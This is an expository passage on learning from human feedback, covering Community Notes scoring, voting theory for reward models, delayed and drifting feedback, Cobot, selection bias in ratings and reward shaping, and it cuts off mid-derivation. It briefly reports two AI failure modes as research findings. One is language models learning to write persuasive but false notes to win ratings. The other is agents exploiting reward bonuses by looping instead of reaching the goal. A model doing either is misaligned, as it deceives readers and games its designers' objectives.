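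### How Community Notes requires agreement

Community Notes, which began at Twitter (now X) under the name Birdwatch, lets users write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. A simple vote would favour whichever political camp had more raters. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, instead predict each rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

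Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient rater u is. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The term iₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and it alone determines whether the public sees the note. The program finds all these values by matrix factorisation, without anyone labelling which side a rater or note is on. It chooses the numbers that best reproduce the ratings in a huge, mostly empty table of raters and notes.

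A penalty keeps the numbers small, and it is five times as heavy on iₙ as on fₙ. Suppose μ is 0.2 and a note has received ratings of 1, all from raters with average leniency and a viewpoint of +1. The program has to account for the remaining 0.8. The exact fit with the smallest penalty sets fₙ to 0.67 and iₙ to only 0.13, because shared viewpoint could explain the praise. If raters at −1 also give the note a 1, shared viewpoint can't explain the agreement, and nearly all of the 0.8 must go to iₙ. A note appears in public when iₙ reaches 0.40.

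Wojcik and colleagues compared this rule with an earlier one that required 84% of ratings to be favourable. In a survey of Twitter users, Democrats found the notes chosen by the new rule about 3 percentage points more helpful than the baselines' notes, and Republicans about 10 points. People who saw the new rule's notes were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post, compared with 22% for the old rule. The researchers had used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to exaggerate how well the chosen one performs. In the next survey, the reduction was 26%.

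The original system also filtered raters by reliability. After a first round of scoring, it dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. Together with a filter on people who had written poor notes, this removed about half of all raters. The reliability filter can't distinguish raters who consistently disagree with the consensus for good reasons from careless ones.

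The system also accounts for only one kind of disagreement. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X's official version still places everyone on a single scale, so its two camps are the people on either side of zero. A group that differs from both camps on some other question gets no protection.

Requiring agreement leaves most notes unpublished. *GitSearch* (2026) counts 169,992 notes on political posts, of which 3.6% had been rated helpful and 92% still needed more ratings. Many of the 92% may have attracted few raters, so that figure doesn't measure disagreement alone. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty on iₙ works like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every new note. On that basis, a note whose score would settle at 0.6 needs about 18 ratings to reach 0.40. If one camp rejects a true correction, the note may never be published.

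### Training language models on ratings from both camps

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposes using these ratings to train language models that write notes. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft, and the system would use the iₙ calculated from those predictions as the reward. People would still decide which notes to publish. The paper reports no training run.

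Li and colleagues see two main dangers in the reward. A model could learn to write false notes that persuade both camps, because raters judge helpfulness and may not check the facts. It could also settle into a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest rewarding novelty as well, and giving raters AI tools that argue for and against a note.

Language models already write notes that appeal to both sides. In a field test on X, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated AI-written notes more favourably than human-written ones. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that six AI writers run by X itself now dominate the programme. In an experiment described in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), an AI drafts a note and revises it as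 contributors' ratings and suggestions arrive, which needs no change to the model's policy.

### Whether any rule is neutral

A developer might hope to avoid taking sides by finding a rule that is fair to everyone. Arrow's impossibility theorem, which *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) summarises, limits what such a rule can do. It concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

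- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count violates the middle condition, as when the misspelled answer C changed the order of A and B. The theorem doesn't apply to average value because it uses more than rankings, but averaging requires somebody to decide how one person's 10 compares with another's.

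Reward models can do worse than the Borda count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues, which shows that when a reward model scores an answer as a weighted sum of its features, Bradley–Terry training can lead it to rank Y above X even if every rater prefers X. The same weights have to fit all the pairs at once, so fitting other pairs better can mean overriding a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) adds that a rule based only on which option wins each majority vote can't guarantee respect for unanimity either, and proposes making small adjustments to the scores of individual options.

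Developers can choose a different voting rule by changing the training formula. *Differential Voting* (2026) gives one formula that approximates Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win, and another that approximates Kemeny's, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Each satisfies some of the conditions used to judge voting rules and violates others. In another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, the policy may pick its answer at random from a mix of options. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) identifies this with maximal lotteries, a voting rule from 1984.

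In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) question whether there should be a single winner. A chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent could say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The researchers had 20 Malaysians judge answers to 107 prompts about local issues. Three people saw each prompt with three answers and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more people. Keeping only the top answer would have discarded the other accepted answers, and making people choose one would have hidden that they accepted several.

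The 79% shows that participants were willing to accept most answers, not that they agreed on particular alternatives. They accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting that share at random would still have given about 80% of prompts two or more majority-backed answers. Their written reasons are more informative. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted practical workplace advice. Two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business custom, because it explained why the question was sensitive.

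Chua and colleagues argue that protecting the worst-off group or personalising answers may not solve the problem, since either method can still select one answer per prompt. They would keep the whole set of valid answers. But somebody must decide what counts as valid, and a two-thirds threshold excludes a view that only one person in three accepts. An answer to the independence question can give both dates. The grant example has no such solution, because even the one-line link makes the answer somewhat worse for the larger group.

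The choice of rule also depends on what the developer recorded. Protecting a group or training a separate model for it usually requires knowing which answers came from the same person. Chhan and colleagues note that public datasets of diverse preferences often omit this information.

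## Feedback that arrives late or out of step with the agent

An agent that keeps learning while it waits for feedback can fall out of step with its raters in three ways. A rater may respond a second or a day after an action, so the agent attributes the feedback to the wrong action. The agent may have already given up the behaviour that the rater judged. Or the rater may judge more strictly on Friday than on Monday.

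### Matching a late reward to the right action

Suppose a person watches a simulated car trying to climb a hill and presses a key whenever it does something good. The car chooses a new action about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can react, so it is already doing something else by the time the person presses the key.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, dealt with this in TAMER, a method for training an agent on live praise and criticism. TAMER divides each key press among recent actions. An action's share is the probability that the person was responding to it:

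credit = probability that the reaction time lies between the time since the action ended and the time since it began

For the car, Knox and Stone assumed that reaction times were equally likely to fall anywhere from 200 to 600 milliseconds.

| When the action took place | Overlap with 200–600 ms | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–150 ms before the key press | none | 0% |
| 150–300 ms before | 100 ms | 25% |
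| 300–450 ms before | 150 ms | 37.5% |
| 450–600 ms before | 150 ms | 37.5% |

TAMER also predicts how the person would score each action. If its predictions for these four actions, from newest to oldest, are 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, their average weighted by credit is 0.2. A key press worth +1 is 0.8 higher than predicted. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a separate score for each action, the second prediction rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.02, the two older ones rise by 0.03 each, and the newest stays the same. The agent always takes the action with the highest predicted score and doesn't plan ahead, because Knox and Stone assume the person has already considered an action's long-term effects.

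Some credit always goes to the wrong actions. This error mostly averages out if different actions surround the good one each time, but not if the agent always makes the same useless move just before it. A wrong guess about reaction times also causes a systematic error. If someone always takes 800 milliseconds to respond and the assumed range excludes that delay, the action they had in mind would never get credit.

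Nineteen people trained the car. For the first five episodes, it reached the hilltop faster on average than a standard learning program. A version of that program tuned for longer training then caught up. Knox and Stone did not test how much of the benefit came from dividing the credit. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to an agent that sees only the screen of a bowling video game, and widened the range of delays to between 0.2 and 4 seconds. After 15 minutes of feedback, the agent played better than people.

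Reaction times don't help when a volunteer waits until lunch to judge a picture from that morning. The system has to store each answer with the picture it concerns, so that the delay doesn't affect how it assigns credit, whether the answer took a second or a day.

Feedback can also come too soon. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that people usually rate a chatbot's answer immediately, although its consequences may appear only after they have followed the advice. For example, a traveller may rate a travel plan highly and later miss a connection while following it.

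### Praise that depends on what the agent did before

TAMER treats a score as a fixed property of an action in a given situation. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people score actions that way in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Crowd workers had to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones, rating each step from −50 to 50. The dog followed one of three scripts. For the first two episodes, it cut through the green squares, took an unnecessarily long detour around them, or took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode, it took the detour in all three scripts.

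| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Average rating of the first step in the third |
|---|---|
| Cut through the green squares | +9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 |

People praised the same step when it followed bad behaviour and criticised it otherwise. Ratings varied widely within each group, and the difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant.

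MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement-learning researchers call the advantage:

advantage of an action = value of taking it − average value of what the agent does now

Suppose cutting through the green is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +6 for a dog that always cuts through the green and −4 for one that always takes the shortest route. The formula explains why the rating changes sign, but it gives a dog that already takes the detour a score of 0. The workers gave that dog −18.3, and they seem to have punished it for failing to improve.

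Early praise can therefore mislead an agent later. Suppose the dog first earns +6 for switching to the detour. Once the detour is a habit, the dog tries the shortest route and earns only 10 − 6 = +4. An agent that stores these numbers as fixed scores will go back to the detour, at least until further feedback lowers the detour's score.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure in a small wheeled robot trained with TAMER. They rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying still in front of a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove off after they rewarded it once for this. TAMER had added the earlier rewards into one large score for staying still. A single reward was smaller than that score, so it lowered the score below the score for moving.

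Their own method, COACH, makes the robot's recent actions more likely after praise and less likely after criticism, without keeping scores. To allow for reaction time, it assigns feedback to the action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier, with smaller effects on the actions before it. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH in under two minutes each, but only three of them with TAMER. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques that COACH was designed to exploit, so ordinary users might get worse results. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can learn poor behaviour even from feedback that follows the advantage formula exactly. They proved that a modified version, which works episode by episode, converges.

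COACH also needs feedback to arrive promptly. If the +6 for the detour arrives after the dog has learned the shortest route, COACH will encourage the detour, although the right score by then is −4.

### Why comparisons of recorded states last longer

A volunteer can compare two kitchen pictures without knowing how well the robot is doing. If the gripper is closer to the handle in one picture, that will still be true after the robot has improved. The volunteer may expect more from the robot by then, but will expect more of both pictures, so the higher standard doesn't affect the comparison. Christiano and colleagues could therefore keep every comparison in a database and go on fitting the reward model to all of them.

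A comparison can become less useful even if it remains correct, as happened with the Pong agent that had only early clips to learn from. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with feedback in which a trainer says how to change an action, for example "more to the left". A model learns these corrections and applies them to the agent's actions. It becomes less reliable because the corrected actions differ from those the trainer judged, so the researchers collect new feedback on the corrected actions in each round. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that a method for training chatbots got worse over successive rounds, probably because it relied on a fixed set of answers that had once satisfied users.

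*Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) describes robots that train without anyone returning them to a starting position. Remote raters judge only which states are closer to the goal, because those judgments do not go out of date. A state with the gripper on the handle, for example, is always close to the goal, but the robot may not know how to get there from where it is now. The system therefore uses the robot's own experience to estimate which states it can currently reach, and updates that estimate as the robot learns.

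### Learning without waiting for raters

Christiano and colleagues let raters answer in their own time. Acting, collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model run as separate processes, so the agent keeps training with the latest reward model if no answers come. Balsells and colleagues use a similar labelling loop in Human Guided Exploration. They sent pictures of their robots' progress to a website, where 40 crowd workers supplied 453 comparisons over eight hours, about one a minute.

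The drawback of this arrangement is that the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that work when the reward changes, and adjusted the predicted rewards to keep their average and spread constant.

Engineers also use "asynchronous" for training spread over many computers, where one machine may work with results that another has already replaced. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) treats this and late clicks from users as examples of the same mathematical problem. However, faster connections between computers can shorten only the first kind of delay, not the time a person takes to answer.

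### What delay costs in theory

Joulani and colleagues calculated how much delayed feedback increases the regret of a program that repeatedly chooses among options, such as which advertisement to show. Regret is the total reward the best single option would have earned minus the total reward the program collected.

In the standard random setting, there are finitely many options, and each option's rewards are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. The delays do not depend on the rewards. Joulani and colleagues prove that

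regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum over options of (shortfall × most answers outstanding)

where regret and the number of outstanding answers are expected values, and an option's shortfall is how much less it earns on average than the best one. Suppose a program makes 10,000 choices between two options whose average rewards differ by 0.1, and its regret without delay would be 100. If every answer comes 99 rounds late, the delay adds at most 0.1 × 99 = 9.9. The cost is small because a late answer about an option is as informative as a prompt one.

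In the adversarial setting, the rewards can follow any sequence, including one that an opponent has designed to mislead the program. The delays still can't depend on the program's choices. Joulani and colleagues' method runs several copies of the program and gives each new choice to a copy that isn't waiting for an answer. If m is the largest number of outstanding answers, it needs m + 1 copies, and

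regret with delay ≤ (m + 1) × regret of one copy over n / (m + 1) choices

With a delay of 99 rounds, each of 100 copies makes 100 choices. If regret without delay is the square root of the number of choices, each copy has a regret of 10, for a total of 1,000. Without the delay, regret over all 10,000 choices would be 100, so the delay multiplies regret by ten.

These are upper limits, and Joulani and colleagues had no proof that the multiplication was unavoidable except where the program also learns what the options it didn't choose would have earned. A robot fits neither setting exactly, because its actions affect which situations it meets next. But raters with stable standards who compare fixed pictures are closer to the random setting, so their lateness alone should probably do limited damage.

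### Raters whose standards change

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more as an agent improves. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for this effect in recordings of 50 people who had scored agents in three video games continuously for five or ten minutes. Nearly identical behaviour often received very different scores at different times, which could be due to rising standards or to inattention.

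Ji and Chen's solution is to compare only scores given within the same five seconds. Suppose a person gives an exploring agent 0.6 and an idle one 0.2 early on, then −0.1 and −0.5 several minutes later. Comparing scores across the two periods would rank early idleness above late exploration, but within each period exploration scores 0.4 higher. Each five-second window contains ten scores, which give 45 comparisons, and very small differences count as ties. The agents did worse without the time limit, which supports the idea that scores are more consistent over short periods.

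The windows do not correct for careless raters. With feedback from all 50 people, agents each trained on one person's comparisons did slightly worse in one game than agents trained on the raw scores. Ji and Chen got their best results by fitting a reward model to each person's comparisons and averaging the models' votes. In two games, this method beat rewards written by experts.

People's comparisons can also change over days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. On the six questions that appeared twice in every session, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average, more often on hard questions. This figure includes changes within a session, so much of it may be random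 error. But models fitted to a person's answers in different sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Among the least stable participants, a model trained on one session became less accurate over later questions in three of four tests.

One remedy is to give old answers less weight. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes work in which reducing their weight exponentially with age kept regret within a proven limit as preferences drifted, while standard DPO got worse. But this weighting limits how precise the average can be. If each new answer reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 1%, the average is never more precise than an ordinary average of about 199 answers, however many people respond. If raters' preferences have not changed, this wastes useful data.

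When preferences change abruptly, an agent needs feedback on what it has just done. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an agent without such feedback can keep making mistakes at a constant rate after a single change. If the agent gets this feedback and corrects itself after its first error, its total mistakes grow only with the number of changes. The proof assumes clear requests and feedback that identifies the right action. Delayed feedback leads to more mistakes after each change, because an agent that hears about its error ten tasks later may repeat it ten times.

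*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to detect drifting raters. Repeating old questions can show that answers have changed, but not which answers to follow. Many of Keswani and colleagues' participants considered fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. Their earlier answers are better if they were tired by then, but their later answers are better if they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and suggest asking people for their reasons.

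## Feedback that is rare, and what silence means

Most of an agent's actions among ordinary users get no feedback, and the people who respond may not think like those who stay silent.

### Cobot and its trainers

Cobot was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world that opened in 1990. LambdaMOO's users move between the rooms of a mansion, chat, and type commands such as "comfort" or "hug" for gestures. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with 5 to 20 users. It was already popular because it could tell people whom they talked to most and who behaved like them. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes what happened from May 2000, when they let the program speak unprompted and learn from users what to say.

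Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users to each other, comment on the mood in the room, bring up sports or politics in one of four ways, or start a roll call in one of two ways. A roll call is a word game in which someone announces a topic, such as "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL", and everyone who agrees joins in. Users could reward or punish Cobot at any time. A hug counted as a weaker reward, and a spanking as a weaker punishment. Cobot attributed this feedback to its latest unprompted action, although users were sometimes responding to something else it had said.

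Isbell and colleagues had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user instead of training one policy on everybody's feedback. Cobot then chose its actions from a mixture of the policies of whoever was present. Tastes differed, so it mattered who was in the room. A single policy would also have had to keep track of some 250 possible visitors, so it would have learned slowly, and users would lose interest if their training had no visible effect. Fewer than 700 training examples arrived each month, according to *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a longer account of the experiment. The researchers also expected a few enthusiasts to give far more feedback than anyone else, and did not want them to dominate Cobot's behaviour.

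In five months, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, so about 95% of its actions got no response. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer, while one, User M, did so 594 times, or 19% of the total.

Twenty responses spread over nine actions is about two per action. For most users, the learned policy stayed close to uniform, choosing each action about 11% of the time. Isbell and colleagues think that most of these users gave too little feedback to reveal a strong preference, and that some may not have had a consistent one. A near-uniform policy therefore doesn't show that a user was indifferent.

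User M's policy chose roll calls 99% of the time. Suppose M was in the room with three users whose policies were still uniform, so that each of them gave roll calls a 22% chance. If the mixture weighted everyone equally, Cobot would start a roll call

(0.99 + 3 × 0.22) / 4 = 41%

of the time, and 22% of the time once M had left. The logs show this pattern, with Cobot's behaviour shifting strongly towards roll calls when M was present and becoming more uniform afterwards. With one policy for everybody, M's taste would have affected the room even when M was away.

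Much less feedback could be enough if it was consistent. User S gave feedback only 69 times, but under the policy for S, Cobot commented on the mood in the room 38% of the time. Some users' preferences also depended on the situation. One disliked roll calls mainly when there had already been several, and another followed Cobot to its own, usually empty room and trained it differently there. But with this design, Cobot couldn't learn anything about the tastes of people who never responded.

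### Why the average reward fell

Researchers usually judge a reinforcement-learning agent by whether its average reward rises. Cobot's average reward fell, even though its policies for Users M and S closely matched what those users had rewarded.

Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. One is boredom, because LambdaMOO's users valued novelty and often came to find a once-popular feature irritating. The other is that users who were getting what they wanted stopped saying so. Suppose 30% of an agent's actions suit a user at first, and the user rewards each of those with one point. The average reward is 0.30 per action. Later, 90% of the actions suit the user, who now rewards only one in ten of those that do. The average reward drops to 0.09, although the agent does the right thing three times as often.

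The evidence for the second explanation comes from only two people, Users M and S, who both gave less feedback as the experiment went on. They may simply have tired of training, and the researchers could not measure boredom, so we can't tell from the logs how much each explanation contributed. However, the total amount of feedback, including both rewards and punishments, also fell, so users were not just switching from reward to punishment.

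### When silence depends on opinion

When people's opinions of an agent's actions affect whether they respond, the feedback is biased as well as noisy. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". If every user instead responded to 5% of the actions regardless of their opinion, the feedback would be a random sample.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users. The 900 who are satisfied each have a 1% chance of giving a rating, and the 100 who are dissatisfied each have a 10% chance. On average, the developer receives 9 approvals and 10 complaints, so the approval rate among ratings is 9/19, or about 47%. The true rate among all users is 90%, and adding more users would not correct the error.

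The size of the bias is easiest to see in log-odds:

log(approvals / complaints) = log(satisfied / dissatisfied) + log(response rate of satisfied / response rate of dissatisfied)

In the example, this is −0.11 = 2.20 − 2.30. If the last term were the same for every chatbot, the developer could still tell which of two chatbots users liked more.

But some failures annoy people more than others. Imagine a second chatbot that satisfies only 700 of its 1,000 users. Its failures are mild, so satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating, with a 1% chance each. This chatbot gets 7 approvals and 3 complaints, for an approval rate of 70%, and appears much better than the one that satisfies 90% of its users.

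A developer who knows the response rates can undo the bias by giving each response a weight of

1 / response rate

Each approval then counts for 100 users and each complaint for 10. The first chatbot's 9 approvals represent 900 satisfied users and its 10 complaints represent 100 dissatisfied ones, which recovers the true rate of 90%. This is inverse-propensity weighting, where a person's propensity is their probability of responding.

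The correction removes the bias but increases the effect of chance, because a few respondents now represent many users. If three fewer satisfied users and three more dissatisfied ones happened to respond, the estimate would be 600/730 = 82%.

### Where the response rates come from

The harder problem is that the developer doesn't know the response rates. Calculating what share of satisfied users responded requires knowing how many users are satisfied, which is what the developer wanted to find out. The 9 approvals and 10 complaints fit very different situations equally well:

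| Users who are satisfied | Response rate of satisfied users | Response rate of dissatisfied users | Expected approvals | Expected complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8% | 2% | 9 | 10 |
| 10% | 9% | 1.1% | 9 | 10 |

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) point out in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that there are two counts and three unknowns. They tested several corrections on 10,232 chatbot answers covering 18 topics, using scores from the language model GPT-4 in place of users' true opinions. By these scores, 62% of the answers were good. They then simulated users who gave more feedback on some topics than on others and were up to ten times as likely to respond when dissatisfied.

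| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 26% |
| Weighting by each topic's overall response rate | 38% |
| Separate response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users, with weak assumptions about both | 30% |
| The same model, with outside knowledge of typical response rates | 55% |

Weighting by topic corrects for some topics attracting more feedback than others. But it gives an approval and a complaint on the same topic equal weight, so it can't correct for dissatisfied users being more likely to respond.

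The estimate was based on outside knowledge that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about two and a half times as often, with a wide margin on both figures. Its 95% interval was 38% to 72%. In 50 repeats with new simulated response rates, the interval always contained the true value, but the estimate was too low 45 times.

This success depended on roughly correct assumptions, and the simulated satisfied users did respond about 7% of the time on average. In another test, users were equally likely to respond whatever they thought. The plain average was then off by only 2.5 percentage points, while the informed model was off by 12.5 because it corrected for a bias that did not exist.

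Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that developers estimate typical response rates from their own counts of approvals and complaints, starting from a guess that about half of all answers are good. They argue that wide margins make this guess harmless. But in the example with 1,000 users, the guess gives response rates of 1.8% and 2%, as in the middle row of the first table. The corrected estimate would therefore centre on the developer's guess of 50%, even though the true share of good answers might be 90%.

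Like the trusted labels discussed earlier, a small random survey can correct a larger, biased set of ratings because it provides information they don't contain. If the developer surveys 100 users chosen at random, all of them answer, and 90 are satisfied, the true share is probably within about 6 points of 90%. If about 900 users are satisfied and 9 left approvals, the response rate among satisfied users is about 1%. The developer can use that rate to correct later ratings for as long as people's habits stay the same.

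People can ignore surveys too. If 80 of the 100 people surveyed reply and 72 of them are satisfied, the share satisfied among all 100 could be from 72% to 92%, depending on how many of the 20 who did not reply are satisfied. The survey is still far more informative than the original ratings, because 981 of the 1,000 users gave no rating.

### Working out what a trainer means by silence

Silence can be feedback as well as a gap in the data. It signals a mistake if the trainer always praises good behaviour, and approval if the trainer only criticises.

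In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) built this idea into a learning method. In their experiments, people trained a cartoon dog to chase away rats that came from 12 points around the edge of the screen. The dog ran towards one of the four sides, and the trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing.

Let s be the chance that a trainer stays silent after a correct action, and t the chance after a wrong one. If the dog has chosen an action that has a probability p of being correct, and the trainer says nothing, the new probability is

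p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × t)

At first the dog knows nothing, so each of its four options has a 25% chance of being correct. Suppose the trainer praises most correct actions and ignores most mistakes, with s at 0.1 and t at 0.9. After a silence, the chance that the dog chose correctly falls from 25% to about 4%. If the trainer instead punishes most mistakes and ignores most correct actions, the values of s and t swap and the chance rises to 75%. If s and t are equal, silence gives the dog no information and the chance stays at 25%. The full method also allows for trainers who press the wrong button or misjudge an action.

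At first, the program can't tell which kind of trainer the dog has. Once explicit rewards and punishments have shown which action is correct for some of the rats, it can check how often the trainer stayed silent after correct and wrong actions for those rats. It can then use these rates to interpret silence for the other rats.

Volunteer trainers, many of them from dog-training communities, mostly praised correct actions and ignored mistakes in 125 sessions. They responded to both correct and wrong actions in 93 sessions, mostly punished in 6, and rarely responded at all in 3. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were much more likely to respond to both, and did so in 151 of 178 sessions when they trained the same dog as the volunteers.

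Loftin and colleagues ran two comparisons with the volunteers. In the first, a version of their method that ignored silence learned the correct response to every rat in 53% of sessions, while two methods that treated feedback as a numerical reward did so in 17% and 19%. One of these two also ignored silence. The other counted it as a reward of zero, as Cobot did, so the average reward for an action that was praised ten times and then met with silence 90 times would drop from 1 to 0.1. Since the winning method did not use silence, its advantage came from treating each response as evidence about which action was correct.

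The second comparison tested whether interpreting silence helps. The version that worked out the trainer's habits learned everything in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version that ignored silence. Only 26 people completed any training, and nearly all had experience of training dogs. They tended to give no feedback after mistakes, which made their silence unusually informative, so the gain would probably be smaller with trainers like the Mechanical Turk workers.

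In one set of experiments, an agent had to identify which of 192 possible behaviours a simulated trainer wanted on a grid. When the trainer mostly punished, an agent that inferred the trainer's feedback habits needed an average of 76 steps and 15 explicit responses, while one that ignored silence needed 191 steps and 37 responses. An agent that assumed the trainer mostly praised usually failed to learn the behaviour, because it mistook the trainer's silent approval for criticism.

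A trainer who only punishes gives less feedback as the agent improves, much like Cobot's satisfied users. A method that accounts for this can keep learning from the silence. But people can also change their habits partway through. One volunteer rewarded every correct action at first, then only some of them once the dog had improved, so silence no longer meant that the dog was wrong. Because the method assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same, it would interpret the later silence incorrectly.

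### Who rates AI products

Loftin and colleagues' trainers were all watching the dog. When people use a product, silence can also mean that they were busy, didn't notice the rating button or have left for good.

Ratings are rarer than they were with Cobot. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied how 372 software developers at Google used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs up or down in about 200 of 36,000 exchanges (0.6%) and in 2% of conversations. These figures leave out people who made ten or fewer requests, some of whom may have tried the assistant and disliked it.

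People also give feedback in their next message, for example by thanking a chatbot or telling it that its answer was wrong. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) examined the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in each of two public collections and found such feedback in 454 from one and 485 from the other.

This yields more feedback but doesn't make it representative. When Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the mood of the developers' messages, about 7% were negative and 1% positive. Counting only the positive and negative messages would put approval at about 12%, even though most messages were neutral. The researchers suggest that users often have to point out a mistake to get a better answer, but don't need to say thank you. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) likewise found that negative feedback was frequent in later messages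 and positive feedback was rare.

A third of the conversations at Google contained only one request, so there was no later message to classify. Some of these users probably got what they needed, and others may have given up. Participants interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) said they reworded their requests because it was easier than explaining the problem, and abandoned a task if it wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes. A developer who treats silence as approval would count those abandoned tasks as successes.

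People who give ratings also differ from those who do not. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely to give a thumbs up or down, and people who had used AI or data-science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, and the sample was not representative; 84% had given some kind of feedback. Among the 78 who had not, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could, so silence from those users is not evidence about the quality of the answers.

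Changes in who responds can also look like changes in the product. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude risked distorting users' beliefs or making value-laden decisions for them. Among conversations that users submitted with feedback, such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different people had started giving feedback.

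None of these studies measures how much more often dissatisfied users respond than satisfied ones, which is the number a developer needs for the correction. Developers could estimate it better by choosing whom to ask rather than waiting for volunteers. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that by May 2024 ChatGPT sometimes asked users to choose between two answers. If a developer asks randomly chosen users and records who declines, it will know how many opinions are missing, though not what they are.

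## Using feedback to choose where to explore, not what to aim for

Developers can try to limit the damage from raters' biases by using raters' judgements only to guide the agent's search, and by defining success separately. Wrong judgements should then slow the agent down without changing its goal.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Developers have long used reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress, to speed up learning. Done carelessly, it changes the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of an agent on a bicycle a few steps from its goal. Every step costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose we add 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still costs 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. If it can do this forever, it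 will earn more than by reaching the goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns

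bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the usual discount on later rewards. With γ at 1 and potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the track, a step forward still earns 3 extra points, but a step back now costs 3 extra. Going forward and back loses 2 points in total, exactly as it did before we added any bonus.

To see why this works in general, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode that starts in state s₀ and ends after T steps in state s_T. Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

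γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

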